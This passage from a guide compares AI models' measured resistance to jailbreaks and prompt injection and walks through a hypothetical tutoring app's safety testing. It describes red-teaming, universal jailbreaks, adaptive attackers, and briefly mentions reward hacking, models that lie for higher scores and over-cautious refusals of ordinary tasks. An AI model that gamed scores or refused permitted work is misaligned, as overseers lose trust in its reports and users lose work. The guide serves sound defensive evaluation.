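The 36% figure also didn't last. By September, GPT-5.6 was no longer on 0DIN's list of the five most vulnerable models, even though the fifth had an attack success rate of only 14%. Either GPT-5.6's rate had fallen below 14% or 0DIN had removed the model from the comparison. The entry for GPT-5.4 still showed the same 492 successes in 1,385 attempts, so part of the table came from an old scan. A developer should check when a model was last tested before relying on its place in a live ranking.

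Testers disagree about GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 as well as GPT-5.6. GPT-5.4 had the highest attack success rate in 0DIN's September list, but it ranked fourth for security in the May edition of F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, with a score of 95.42. GPT-5.5 entered F5's rankings with a much lower score, 65.35, but FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it in its test. A company that read only one tester's results could easily pick a model that another tester considers weak.

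### Models released since July

FAR.AI's July tests came before GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. FAR.AI plans to add new models as they appear, so developers can check its current leaderboard for these three. The results below come from other testers and mostly measure something slightly different.

In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so about a fifth as many got past Astra as got past Sol. But OpenAI's fixed prompts favour the newer model, because OpenAI chose them for their success against older ones. OpenAI took half of the prompts in its main fixed tests from an attacker it hadn't used in training, to test whether Astra had learned more than how to recognise its training examples.

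OpenAI also tested Astra against attackers that adapt over several turns. For a given number of attempts, Astra passed only if it withstood every one, a measure close to what a developer needs to know. OpenAI reports an improvement over earlier models.

A newer version of a model doesn't always resist jailbreaks better. In November 2026 OpenAI described GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company as saying it changed when both models refuse high-risk requests "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". He adds that this only partly fixed the problem. Developers whose provider automatically switches them to the latest version could therefore lose some protection.

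Scores can also rise quickly. F5 gave Grok 4.3 only 16.25 in July, but in a later, undated edition of the F5 Labs table, Grok 4.7 at its high reasoning setting is third with 93.31. xAI may have greatly improved its safeguards, or Grok 4.7 may be good at resisting F5's attacks in particular. Grok 4.5, a version between those two, was the weakest of the four models FAR.AI tested. The new score is a reason to test Grok again, but one vendor's figure isn't enough to justify choosing it over Claude or GPT.

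#### Prompt injection results

The most relevant independent figure for Gemini 4 Argon measures resistance to prompt injection, not jailbreaks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Attackers succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, the lowest rate reported, with Anthropic's models close behind.

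OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect prompt injections in its own automated test, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's failure rate of 0.21% is about a tenth of Gemini's 2.3%, but it is for a single attack. If attacks succeeded independently, at least one of 15 would succeed 3.1% of the time, which is slightly worse than Gemini's figure. This calculation removes Astra's apparent advantage, but it doesn't rank the models, because the attacks were different.

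These results matter most for an assistant that reads emails or web pages. Gray Swan also reports figures for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score on a task without doing the work. Claude Opus 5.5's 4.1% is one of these figures, not an attack success rate. On direct misuse, the tracker shows that safeguards against chemical and biological requests weaken under sustained pressure.

### Self-harm, hate speech and fraud

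In 2025, Knight and colleagues complained that tests of safeguards concentrated on broad harms and neglected national security. The recent comparisons of named flagship models discussed here come closer to having the opposite problem. The most thorough of them, FAR.AI's, doesn't include self-harm, hate speech or ordinary fraud.

OpenAI does test such subjects, though only on its own models. The Astra system card covers difficult conversations about self-harm and violence in which the user's intent is clear only from the conversation as a whole. For example, a pupil might write several messages about how much he hates a classmate, then ask about her route home. OpenAI reports large gains for Astra on all of these tests. It built its broader test of difficult conversations from cases that existing models had handled badly, so the scores don't estimate how often Astra fails in ordinary use.

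For users under 18, Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories that OpenAI tested. The largest gains were on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges. OpenAI ran this test with its protections for under-18s in place, and the model applies its stricter rules when a user is known or predicted to be under 18. A developer who builds on the API should therefore tell the model that its users are teenagers and test whether it applies those rules. OpenAI's terms exclude children under 13, so Astra is still unsuitable for a seven-year-old's reading tutor.

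The evidence on hate speech and fraud is thinner. In a test that combined text and images, Astra did slightly worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on hate, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. OpenAI also reports that Astra acts more safely when it has access to other software and someone asks it to commit fraud. Neither result helps a bank choose between Astra and a Claude model, because OpenAI compared Astra only with its own earlier models.

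In FAR.AI's test, models without a jailbreak almost always refused requests that stated a malicious aim. With a jailbreak, according to Gleave, those requests were barely harder to get answered than the disguised technical ones. This matters for everyday harms because a model that refuses a pupil who openly asks for help humiliating a classmate may comply once he adds a jailbreak. The developer's input check might still block his message because it states his aim.

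Providers also disagree about what they need to fix. Gleave said that when FAR.AI reports a serious universal jailbreak, one provider may treat it as an emergency while another replies that it isn't on the company's roadmap. An application developer comparing two providers can ask each how it would respond to a jailbreak on the subject that matters most to the application.

### Open-weight models

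Open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, according to a summary published with Davies's talk. Gleave said FAR.AI tests every leading open-weight release and has never needed more than a few hours to break one. FAR.AI left these models off the first leaderboard while it works out a fair standard for them.

Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro to draft harmful requests for their test and to supply sample answers for the grading criteria. Closed models often refused even to rate the requests.

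The 15-fold figure probably overstates the danger for a developer who runs an open-weight model on a private server. Part of the difference arises because anyone with the weights can retrain the model until it no longer refuses. A pupil using a tutoring app can send it messages but cannot alter the company's copy.

The developer still has no provider's filter to rely on. An attacker can also download the same model, practise on it indefinitely without risking suspension, and then use the successful attacks on the app.

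Tests that send only text suggest that many open-weight models resist jailbreaks poorly even when unmodified. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Models Caught Handing Out Weapons Instructions* reports that in an October 2025 NBC News investigation, OpenAI's two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, gave explicit answers to 97.2% of 250 harmful queries. In 0DIN's July table, attacks worked 62% of the time on Meta's Llama 4 Scout and 46% on Llama 4 Maverick, the two highest rates.

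Capable new models can also have weak security. F5 scored GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, within a few points of Claude Opus 4.8 on general performance but gave it only 46.58 for security. A developer who chose GLM-5.2 for its ability would need to put much more work into the checks around it.

Some open-weight models do better. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B scored 92.37 in F5's May table, about six points below the top score. This is one vendor's index, and GPT-5.4's high place in the same table shows how much testers' results can differ. But the score is enough to show that not every open-weight model is easy to jailbreak with text alone.

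Prompt injection results span a similar range. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives Gray Swan's attack success rates as 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Both rates are too high for either model to read strangers' emails while it has access to anything valuable. Gray Swan developed 12 of the tracker's tests with Nvidia, so Nemotron's last place is at least a sign that the partnership didn't secure it a good score.

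None of the open-weight systems that MLCommons tested anonymously got a grade above "Good" for jailbreak resistance. Six dropped two grades under attack, five of them from "Good" to "Poor".

### Small and cheap models

NBC's results seem to be a strong warning to toy makers against using smaller models, even though they cost less. GPT-5 refused in all 20 of its tests, while jailbreaks succeeded in 49% of attempts on the smaller GPT-5-mini.

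The difference is real, but 20 tests are too few to show that GPT-5 was close to unbreakable. A model that failed 14% of the time would have about a 5% chance of passing all 20 independent tests. Both models are also old now.

Other testers found that some small models resist better than larger ones. In 0DIN's September table, attacks worked 17% of the time on GPT-5 mini and 14% on Claude 4.5 Haiku, Anthropic's small model, compared with 36% on the larger GPT-5.4. The comparison with GPT-5 mini isn't exact, because 0DIN used 1,598 attacks on it and 1,385 on the other two. In the Cisco study by Conley and Chang, the two small versions of GPT-5.4 also resisted better than the large one in conversations.

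Anthropic's small models did especially well in F5's tables. Claude Haiku 4.5 came first in May with 98.32, ahead of the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In the later table, Claude Haiku 5.5 came second with 94.61, just ahead of Claude Opus 5 at 93.05. Haiku 5.5 scored 43.4% on general performance and Opus 5 scored 50.8%, so a developer who chose Haiku 5.5 over Opus 5 would lose some ability but apparently no security.

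GPT-5.4 Nano, OpenAI's smallest model, fell from 91.49 to 74.73 between two editions of F5's table. Other models lost 10 to 18 points in the same update. So many drops at once suggest that F5 had changed its attacks, not that the models had become weaker. GPT-5.4 Nano may have been able to resist the old attacks but not new ones, which is a good reason to look at several months of results.

A model's size is a poor guide to how well it resists jailbreaks. A toy maker with a small budget can reasonably start with one of Anthropic's Haiku models, since two testers using different methods both found an earlier version fairly resistant. Neither tested an hour-long conversation with a child, so the toy maker would still have to do that.

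A developer also needs to know when an application changes models. According to TechRepublic, ChatGPT sometimes passed users to GPT-5-mini after they reached a usage limit. A tutoring company might send messages to a cheaper model at busy times. If 2% of attacks succeed against the main model and 40% succeed against the cheaper one, an attacker can wait for a busy period. Every model that can answer a user therefore needs to pass the same tests.

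### Choosing among the tests

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, notes that there is no accepted way to compare safeguards across models, even for biology. The evidence still suggests that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resist jailbreaks seeking help with weapons and cyberattacks better than Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 do. The gap FAR.AI found was far too large for its grading errors to explain, and FAR.AI has no model to sell.

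No public test discussed here shows a clear best choice among current models for resisting requests that involve bullying, cheating or sexual content. A developer can use the results to shortlist two or three models, then test each on difficult conversations from the application itself. The table lists how each test can help with the shortlist.

| Test | Date | What it supports | Tester's interest |
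|---|---|---|---|
| Timm and colleagues | June and July 2026 | Preferring Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol where users might seek help with weapons or cyberattacks | Nonprofit that promotes its own minimum standard for safeguards |
| Davies | December 2025 | Expecting weaker protection outside biology, whichever provider is used | Government institute that works with OpenAI and Anthropic to fix attacks |
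| 0DIN | July and September 2026 | Checking a shortlisted model against known exploits | Promotes its collection of exploits to security teams |
| F5 Labs | May 2026 onwards | Considering Claude Haiku models, and watching for scores that fall when attacks change | Sells security products |
| Conley and Chang | 2026 | Testing whole conversations as well as single prompts | Cisco sells security products |
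| OpenAI | September 2026 | Preferring GPT-6 Astra to GPT-5.6 Sol, but not to another company's model | Sells the models it tested |
| Gray Swan, reported by iAfrica | December 2026 | Choosing a model that reads outside text, such as Gemini 4 Argon | Develops testing tools, and built some of these tests with Nvidia |
| NBC News, reported by TechRepublic | October 2025 | Testing small and fallback models separately | News organisation with no model or security tool in the comparison |

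## Testing the model and its filters together

Developers can't tell from public rankings how a model will behave inside their application. The system prompt changes what the model answers, and a filter helps only with the harmful replies that model produces. Safeguards can also interfere with each other. Alotaibi and Ahmed's full stack refused more harmless prompts than would be expected from testing its parts separately.

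The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, distinguishes output testing from component testing. Output testing evaluates the whole application by what the user sees. Component testing means testing one part alone, or switching it off to see what changes. A developer needs output tests to decide whether to launch, and component tests mainly to find out why the application failed.

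### An invented tutoring app

A hypothetical company is building a tutoring app for pupils aged 13 to 17. All the figures in this example are also invented. Model A ranks first in a public ranking of resistance to jailbreaks about weapons and cyberattacks. Model B is in the middle, and Model C, the cheapest, is last.

The company is considering three filter arrangements:

- **No added filter:** the app relies on the model and whatever filters its provider applies.
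- **General classifier:** a free moderation tool checks each reply against a fixed list of harms.
- **Tutor filter:** a guard model reads the conversation and the reply against the company's own policy, and ordinary code checks the reply against a list of test answers.

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends five steps: state what the safeguards must achieve, list them, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessment, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. The institute wrote these steps for developers of the most capable models, but they also suit a tutoring company. The document also suggests that each requirement name the attackers and the assumptions, because "the app is safe" is too vague to test.

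The company requires that a pupil who uses the chat window for up to an hour, without special software, be unable to get the app to complete assessed work, encourage self-harm or disordered eating, produce sexual content, help with bullying, or give dangerous instructions.

Assessed work is on the list because of the app's purpose. The UK government's *Generative AI* standards, which cover educational products in England, expect a tutor to start with hints and to show a full solution only after the pupil has made a genuine attempt. A general-purpose model that writes the whole essay meets its provider's standards for helpfulness but does not meet these.

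IMDA advises developers to set pass marks before testing, so that nobody can move them to suit the results. It also recommends "hard gates" for severe harms, where a single known failure is enough to stop a launch. The company sets these limits:

- no failures on self-harm or sexual content
- misses on at most 2% of the harmful test set
- at most 2% of ordinary questions left unanswered
- an average delay of no more than 3 seconds
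- a cost of no more than £8 per 1,000 messages

Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, sets its default pass mark at 95% safe responses. A developer shouldn't copy that number without also copying the test prompts, because any application can score 95% on an easy enough test.

### Writing the two test sets

The harmful set has 500 items, 100 for each of the five harms. Teachers and a child-safety specialist write them, using what pupils typed during a pilot in three schools. Public collections can also supply ideas, and IMDA points to MinorBench, a set of unsafe questions that children might ask, built partly with education in mind. But no public collection contains this company's test answers or the slang used in these schools.

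The 100 items for each harm include 70 single messages and 30 conversations in which a simulated pupil replies to the tutor. *SafeTutors* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for AI tutors in mathematics, physics and chemistry, argues for judging full tutoring interactions instead of single turns. Some of the company's conversations last 40 minutes because the talking panda took 30 to 40 minutes to go wrong.

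The harmless set has 1,000 items. Pupils in the pilot typed 800 of them, and teachers wrote the other 200 to resemble harmful requests, including questions about Macbeth's murders, contraception and Nazi propaganda. The company counts errors separately for each group. Otherwise, it could make the false-alarm rate look better or worse by changing the mix.

The company also writes 200 practice prompts for developing the tutor filter's policy, and nobody working on the filter sees the main test sets. If the staff kept adjusting the policy until the filter passed the 500 harmful items, a perfect score would show only that it could handle those 500.

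### Running and grading the combinations

Three models and three filter arrangements make nine combinations. For single messages, the company can save each model's reply and pass it through each filter arrangement. This costs less than generating new replies and removes one source of random variation. The company has to run the conversations separately for each combination, because a blocked reply changes what the pupil types next.

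A language model grades the results by checking whether the text that reached the pupil broke the company's rules. It should be a different model from the one that powers the tutor's filter. If the same model does both jobs, a harmful reply that it fails to detect passes both the filter and the test.

People then check the grader by reading every reply it marked as harmful and a random 300 that it passed, without seeing which model wrote them. If they find three harmful replies among the 300, the grader overlooks about five in every 500. That matters little for a combination with 160 misses, but it could double the count for one with five. The company therefore has people read every reply from the three combinations that use the tutor filter.

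The table gives the corrected results. Harmless requests count as unanswered whether the model refused or a filter blocked the exchange.

| Model | Added filter | Misses (of 500) | Harmless requests unanswered (of 1,000) | Average delay | Cost per 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 60 | 60 | 2.4 s | £9.00 |
| A | General classifier | 52 | 66 | 2.6 s | £9.00 |
| A | Tutor filter | 30 | 78 | 3.1 s | £10.50 |
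| B | None | 85 | 15 | 1.8 s | £5.00 |
| B | General classifier | 61 | 21 | 2.0 s | £5.00 |
| B | Tutor filter | 8 | 34 | 2.5 s | £6.50 |
| C | None | 160 | 10 | 0.9 s | £1.00 |
| C | General classifier | 118 | 17 | 1.1 s | £1.00 |
| C | Tutor filter | 27 | 30 | 1.6 s | £2.50 |

### Why the top-ranked model loses

Without added filters, Model A has the fewest misses, as its public ranking would suggest. With the tutor filter, Model B has 8 misses and Model A has 30, because the filter stops 77 of B's 85 harmful replies but only half of A's 60.

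The difference comes from how the two models fail. When B does a pupil's homework, it usually states the answer outright, which the filter recognises. A tends to give a series of hints that together make up the whole solution, but each hint looks like good tutoring on its own. Of A's 30 remaining misses, 21 involve assessed work.

The public ranking correctly put A ahead of B on dangerous instructions. With the tutor filter, A had no misses in this category and B had one. But pupils will ask a tutor to write an essay much more often than they will ask it for help with weapons.

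A also leaves more harmless requests unanswered. With the tutor filter, it failed to answer 28 of the 800 ordinary questions (3.5%), compared with 6 (0.75%) for B. Most of B's 34 errors were on the 200 questions that teachers wrote to be difficult.

A component test can show whether the tutor filter could be changed to suit A. IMDA recommends checking the score a filter gave each harmful reply it missed. If the scores were just below the threshold, lowering the threshold would help but cause more false alarms. If the filter gave A's chains of hints very low scores, the company would have to rewrite the policy or find another check.

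C with the tutor filter is a reasonable runner-up. It missed about as many harmful replies as A did, for less than a quarter of the cost. A company might choose it if it could accept the app doing pupils' homework more often, but not if it had promised schools that the app wouldn't do this.

B with the tutor filter meets every limit except the hard gate. In two of its eight misses, it gave dieting advice to a pupil who had described signs of an eating disorder. A and C also fail the gate, so none of the nine combinations is ready to launch. The company changes the policy so that such messages lead to a supportive reply and an alert to the school, then tests B again.

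### How many prompts are enough

Rerunning the two failed conversations would show only whether the company had fixed those two, so it writes 300 new prompts on self-harm and eating disorders. If the revised app passes them all, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%. This is because an app with a true failure rate of p would pass 300 independent trials with probability (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. A quick approximation of the bound is 3 divided by the number of trials.

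If pupils sent 2,000 such messages a month, an upper bound of 1% would still allow for up to 20 bad replies a month. This is one reason for the alert to the school, which is sent whether or not the model's reply is good.

IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. That is enough to find common failures, but if 30 prompts produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%, and with 50 prompts about 6%. For a test that an application must pass before release, I would want at least 300 prompts.

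The trials also have to be independent. Ten rewordings of each of 30 questions make 300 prompts, but if the app handles all ten versions of a question the same way, the 300 prompts provide only about as much information as 30. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore treats each question and its rewordings as one unit. It also cites Messing's finding that the standard errors reported in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60% too small. The true standard errors would then be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large as the reported ones.

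Comparing two arrangements takes more prompts than many developers expect. If each arrangement faces its own random set of prompts, the number needed for each is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

Here p1 and p2 are the two failure rates. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Distinguishing a 5% failure rate from 10% takes about 430 prompts per arrangement, and distinguishing 1% from 2% takes about 2,300. With only the 100 prompts for a single harm, the company could reliably distinguish a 5% failure rate only from a rate of about 18% or more, so it shouldn't conclude much from small differences on bullying alone.

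Testing both arrangements on the same prompts usually makes a difference between them easier to detect. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends analysing the difference on each question instead of comparing two averages. With the tutor filter, A and B both failed on 4 of the 500 prompts, A alone failed on 26, and B alone failed on 4. If the two were equally good, the 30 prompts on which they differed should split roughly evenly. A split at least as uneven as 26 to 4 would then happen by chance less than once in 10,000 times.

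Nine combinations allow 36 pairwise comparisons, so a few differences will probably look significant by chance. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) reanalysed a public ranking of nine models on a general knowledge test and corrected for its 36 comparisons. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were no longer significant. B's advantage over A would easily remain significant after this correction. The difference between A's 30 misses and C's 27 wouldn't be significant even without it.

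A model can also answer the same prompt differently each time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that this variation was typically larger than the variation from the choice of questions, so averaging several runs can make a comparison much more precise. Moderation tools vary too. *Building Effective Safety Guardrails in AI Education Tools* (2025) describes Aila, a lesson-planning assistant from Oak National Academy, whose separate moderation agent doesn't always reach the same decision. Unlike Aila, the invented tutor has no teacher between the AI's output and the pupils, so its company should run each hard-gate prompt several times and count any failure.

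### Attackers who adapt

The 500 harmful items stay the same whatever the app replies, whereas a pupil who gets a refusal can try something else, learn from the result and pass on whatever works. A fixed test set therefore measures how often the app fails on anticipated requests, and a persistent attacker can usually make it fail far more often.

Suppose the company hires two outside testers for three days. On the fixed set, B with the tutor filter failed on 3 of the 100 items about assessed work. On the second day, a tester finds an approach that gets a complete essay in 17 of 20 conversations. Both results can be correct, because the 3% failure rate comes from requests written in advance and the 85% rate comes from conversations held after someone had found a weakness.

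The company still needs the fixed set to compare the nine combinations, because it tests each one on the same items. Outside testers might work harder on one model than another, or get lucky. The company should use the fixed set to choose a combination and adaptive testing to decide whether that combination is good enough.

Adaptive testing can be partly automated. IMDA describes a test of Changi Airport's customer service chatbot in which the firm Prism Eval used software that kept revising its prompts in response to the chatbot's replies. In another case, the firm AIDX tested a public health chatbot with about 500 benchmark cases and 700 adversarial prompts, and found that tests needed realistic user behaviour as well as synthetic prompts. To test a tutor, I would start with people who know how teenagers get round rules.

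The company's own staff should attack the app first, because this costs little and OpenAI advises developers to do it anyway. Outside testers become worthwhile when one failure could seriously hurt someone, or when the people who built the filters also wrote the tests. The AI Security Institute recommends using third parties either to gather evidence or to assess the developer's evidence. A small company that can't afford a red-teaming firm could at least ask a child-safety charity to review its prompts and a sample of its grades.

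The UK government's standards call for developers to include children in safety testing. But IMDA warns that red teaming can expose testers to distressing material. A sensible division would be for teenagers, with their parents' consent, to try to get their homework done, and for trained adults to run the tests involving sexual content and self-harm.

### When the model or a filter changes

Pinning a model means requesting an exact version instead of a general name that the provider can redirect to a newer version. The company should pin Model B on the day it finishes testing, because otherwise pupils may get a version that nobody has tested in the app.

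Pinning a model version can't keep it available forever. *AI Assurance* (2026) says that providers retire models within 12 to 18 months of general release and advises companies to treat a change of model as a new release. If an app uses a model for several tasks, such as sorting questions, writing replies and checking safety, each use needs retesting.

Safety behaviour can differ between versions of a model. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) gave several of Anthropic's Claude models the same programming tasks. For one prompt with missing data, Claude Haiku 3.5 produced the requested output, while Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 returned an empty result because of security concerns. A developer who switched from Haiku 3.5 to one of the newer models would have found that the app was more cautious and no longer worked for that task.

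The same tests suggest that behaviour might change even without a new version. Database code from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. *Test Before You Deploy* suggests that the provider may have changed its infrastructure without announcing it. That is possible, but the study was small and manual, and a model's answers vary from run to run, so one pass followed by one failure is weak evidence. Repeating the task 20 times on each day would have shown more reliably whether anything had changed.

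*RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure of change between versions, the share of requests that lead to a different type of outcome:

D = number of requests whose outcome changed / number of requests tested

Suppose the company runs all 1,500 prompts on a new version of Model B, and 45 lead to a different outcome, such as a refusal instead of an answer, so D is 3%. The new version fixed six of the old misses but introduced seven new ones, so the total rose only from 8 to 9. If the seven include a reply about self-harm, the company shouldn't switch.

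To interpret D, the company also needs to know how much the outcomes vary when nothing has changed, which it can measure by running the old version twice, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does in its null test. If 30 outcomes differ between those two runs, much of the 3% is probably ordinary variation. D doesn't count replies that get worse but are still answers, so the company still has to grade the replies.

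A moderation tool needs the same testing, even when its maker reports that an update is more accurate. *Alteron* (2026) describes a text classifier whose accuracy rose from 46% to 73% after an update. Among 7,513 examples that both versions had classified correctly, the share that still passed a check after extra spaces were inserted fell from 69% to 45%. Pupils often type with odd spacing, so an update like this could make the tutor's filter worse in practice.

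IMDA recommends repeating the original tests after any significant change to the app, including its system prompt, and running a smaller set at regular intervals. *RADE* adds a fresh set of prompts, because a system can keep passing old tests while failing on new kinds of request. The company might run 150 prompts every week, which would probably reveal a sudden collapse in the safeguards but not a rise in misses from 1.6% to 3%. It also has reason to test again when someone discovers a new way around safeguards, even if the app hasn't changed.

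Before signing a contract, the company should also ask the provider some of the questions in *Silent Updates* (2026), which examines what providers disclose about changes to their models. How many days' notice will the provider give before it withdraws a version? Does the provider repeat its safety evaluation after an update and publish the results? Will the old and new versions be available at the same time? Without that overlap, the company can't compare the versions side by side or go back to the old one.

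### After launch

Pupils will soon send messages that no tester thought of. The company can look for failures by reading a random sample of conversations, but this often misses rare harms. Suppose the app handles 200,000 conversations a month and reviewers find nothing harmful in a random 300. The upper bound on the share of harmful conversations is again about 1%, or 2,000 conversations a month.

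Reviewers should therefore also read conversations that are more likely to contain a failure, such as very long ones, those with a filter score just below the threshold, and those that continue after a block. The company has to count this targeted sample separately and use only the random sample to estimate how common failures are, because the targeted one would greatly exaggerate the rate. Both samples should follow the company's limits on accessing and storing children's conversations.

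User reports can reveal failures that neither sample includes. OpenAI recommends giving users an easy way to report problems and having a person monitor it. A tutoring app could put a report button beside each reply. But many pupils won't report the app for writing their essay, so the company should also invite reports from teachers and parents.

Appeals help the company find ordinary questions that the app wrongly left unanswered. If the app receives a million ordinary questions a month and fails to answer 0.75% of them, that is 7,500 questions. Pupils should be able to mark a block as a mistake, and a person should review a sample of these appeals. The company can add confirmed mistakes to its test set of harmless questions. It shouldn't let appeals loosen the filter automatically, because pupils trying to get round the filter can appeal too.

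Under the UK government's standards, products should tell pupils in age-appropriate language why they blocked something. This partly conflicts with the security advice to reveal little in a refusal. The app can say "I can't write assessed work for you, but I can help you plan it" without revealing which check blocked the request or how high the score was. Under the same standards, products should also alert a school's safeguarding lead to possible safeguarding issues, and the company should send these alerts without waiting for an appeal or a monthly review.

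Finally, the company needs a way to switch off one feature without shutting down the whole app. If the tutor's historical role-play starts producing sexual content, staff should be able to disable role-play within minutes and leave the maths help running. If the problem starts after a model update, they may be able to return to the previous version. If the tutor filter fails, the app can offer only checked lesson pages until the filter works again.

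The company should decide before launch who can use the switch and what justifies it. One confirmed hard-gate failure would be a sensible reason to disable the feature involved, even if it later proves to be an isolated case. Someone with that authority has to be reachable on a Sunday evening, when many pupils do their homework. Staff should practise using the switch in the live app and check that it works for pupils who already have a conversation open.
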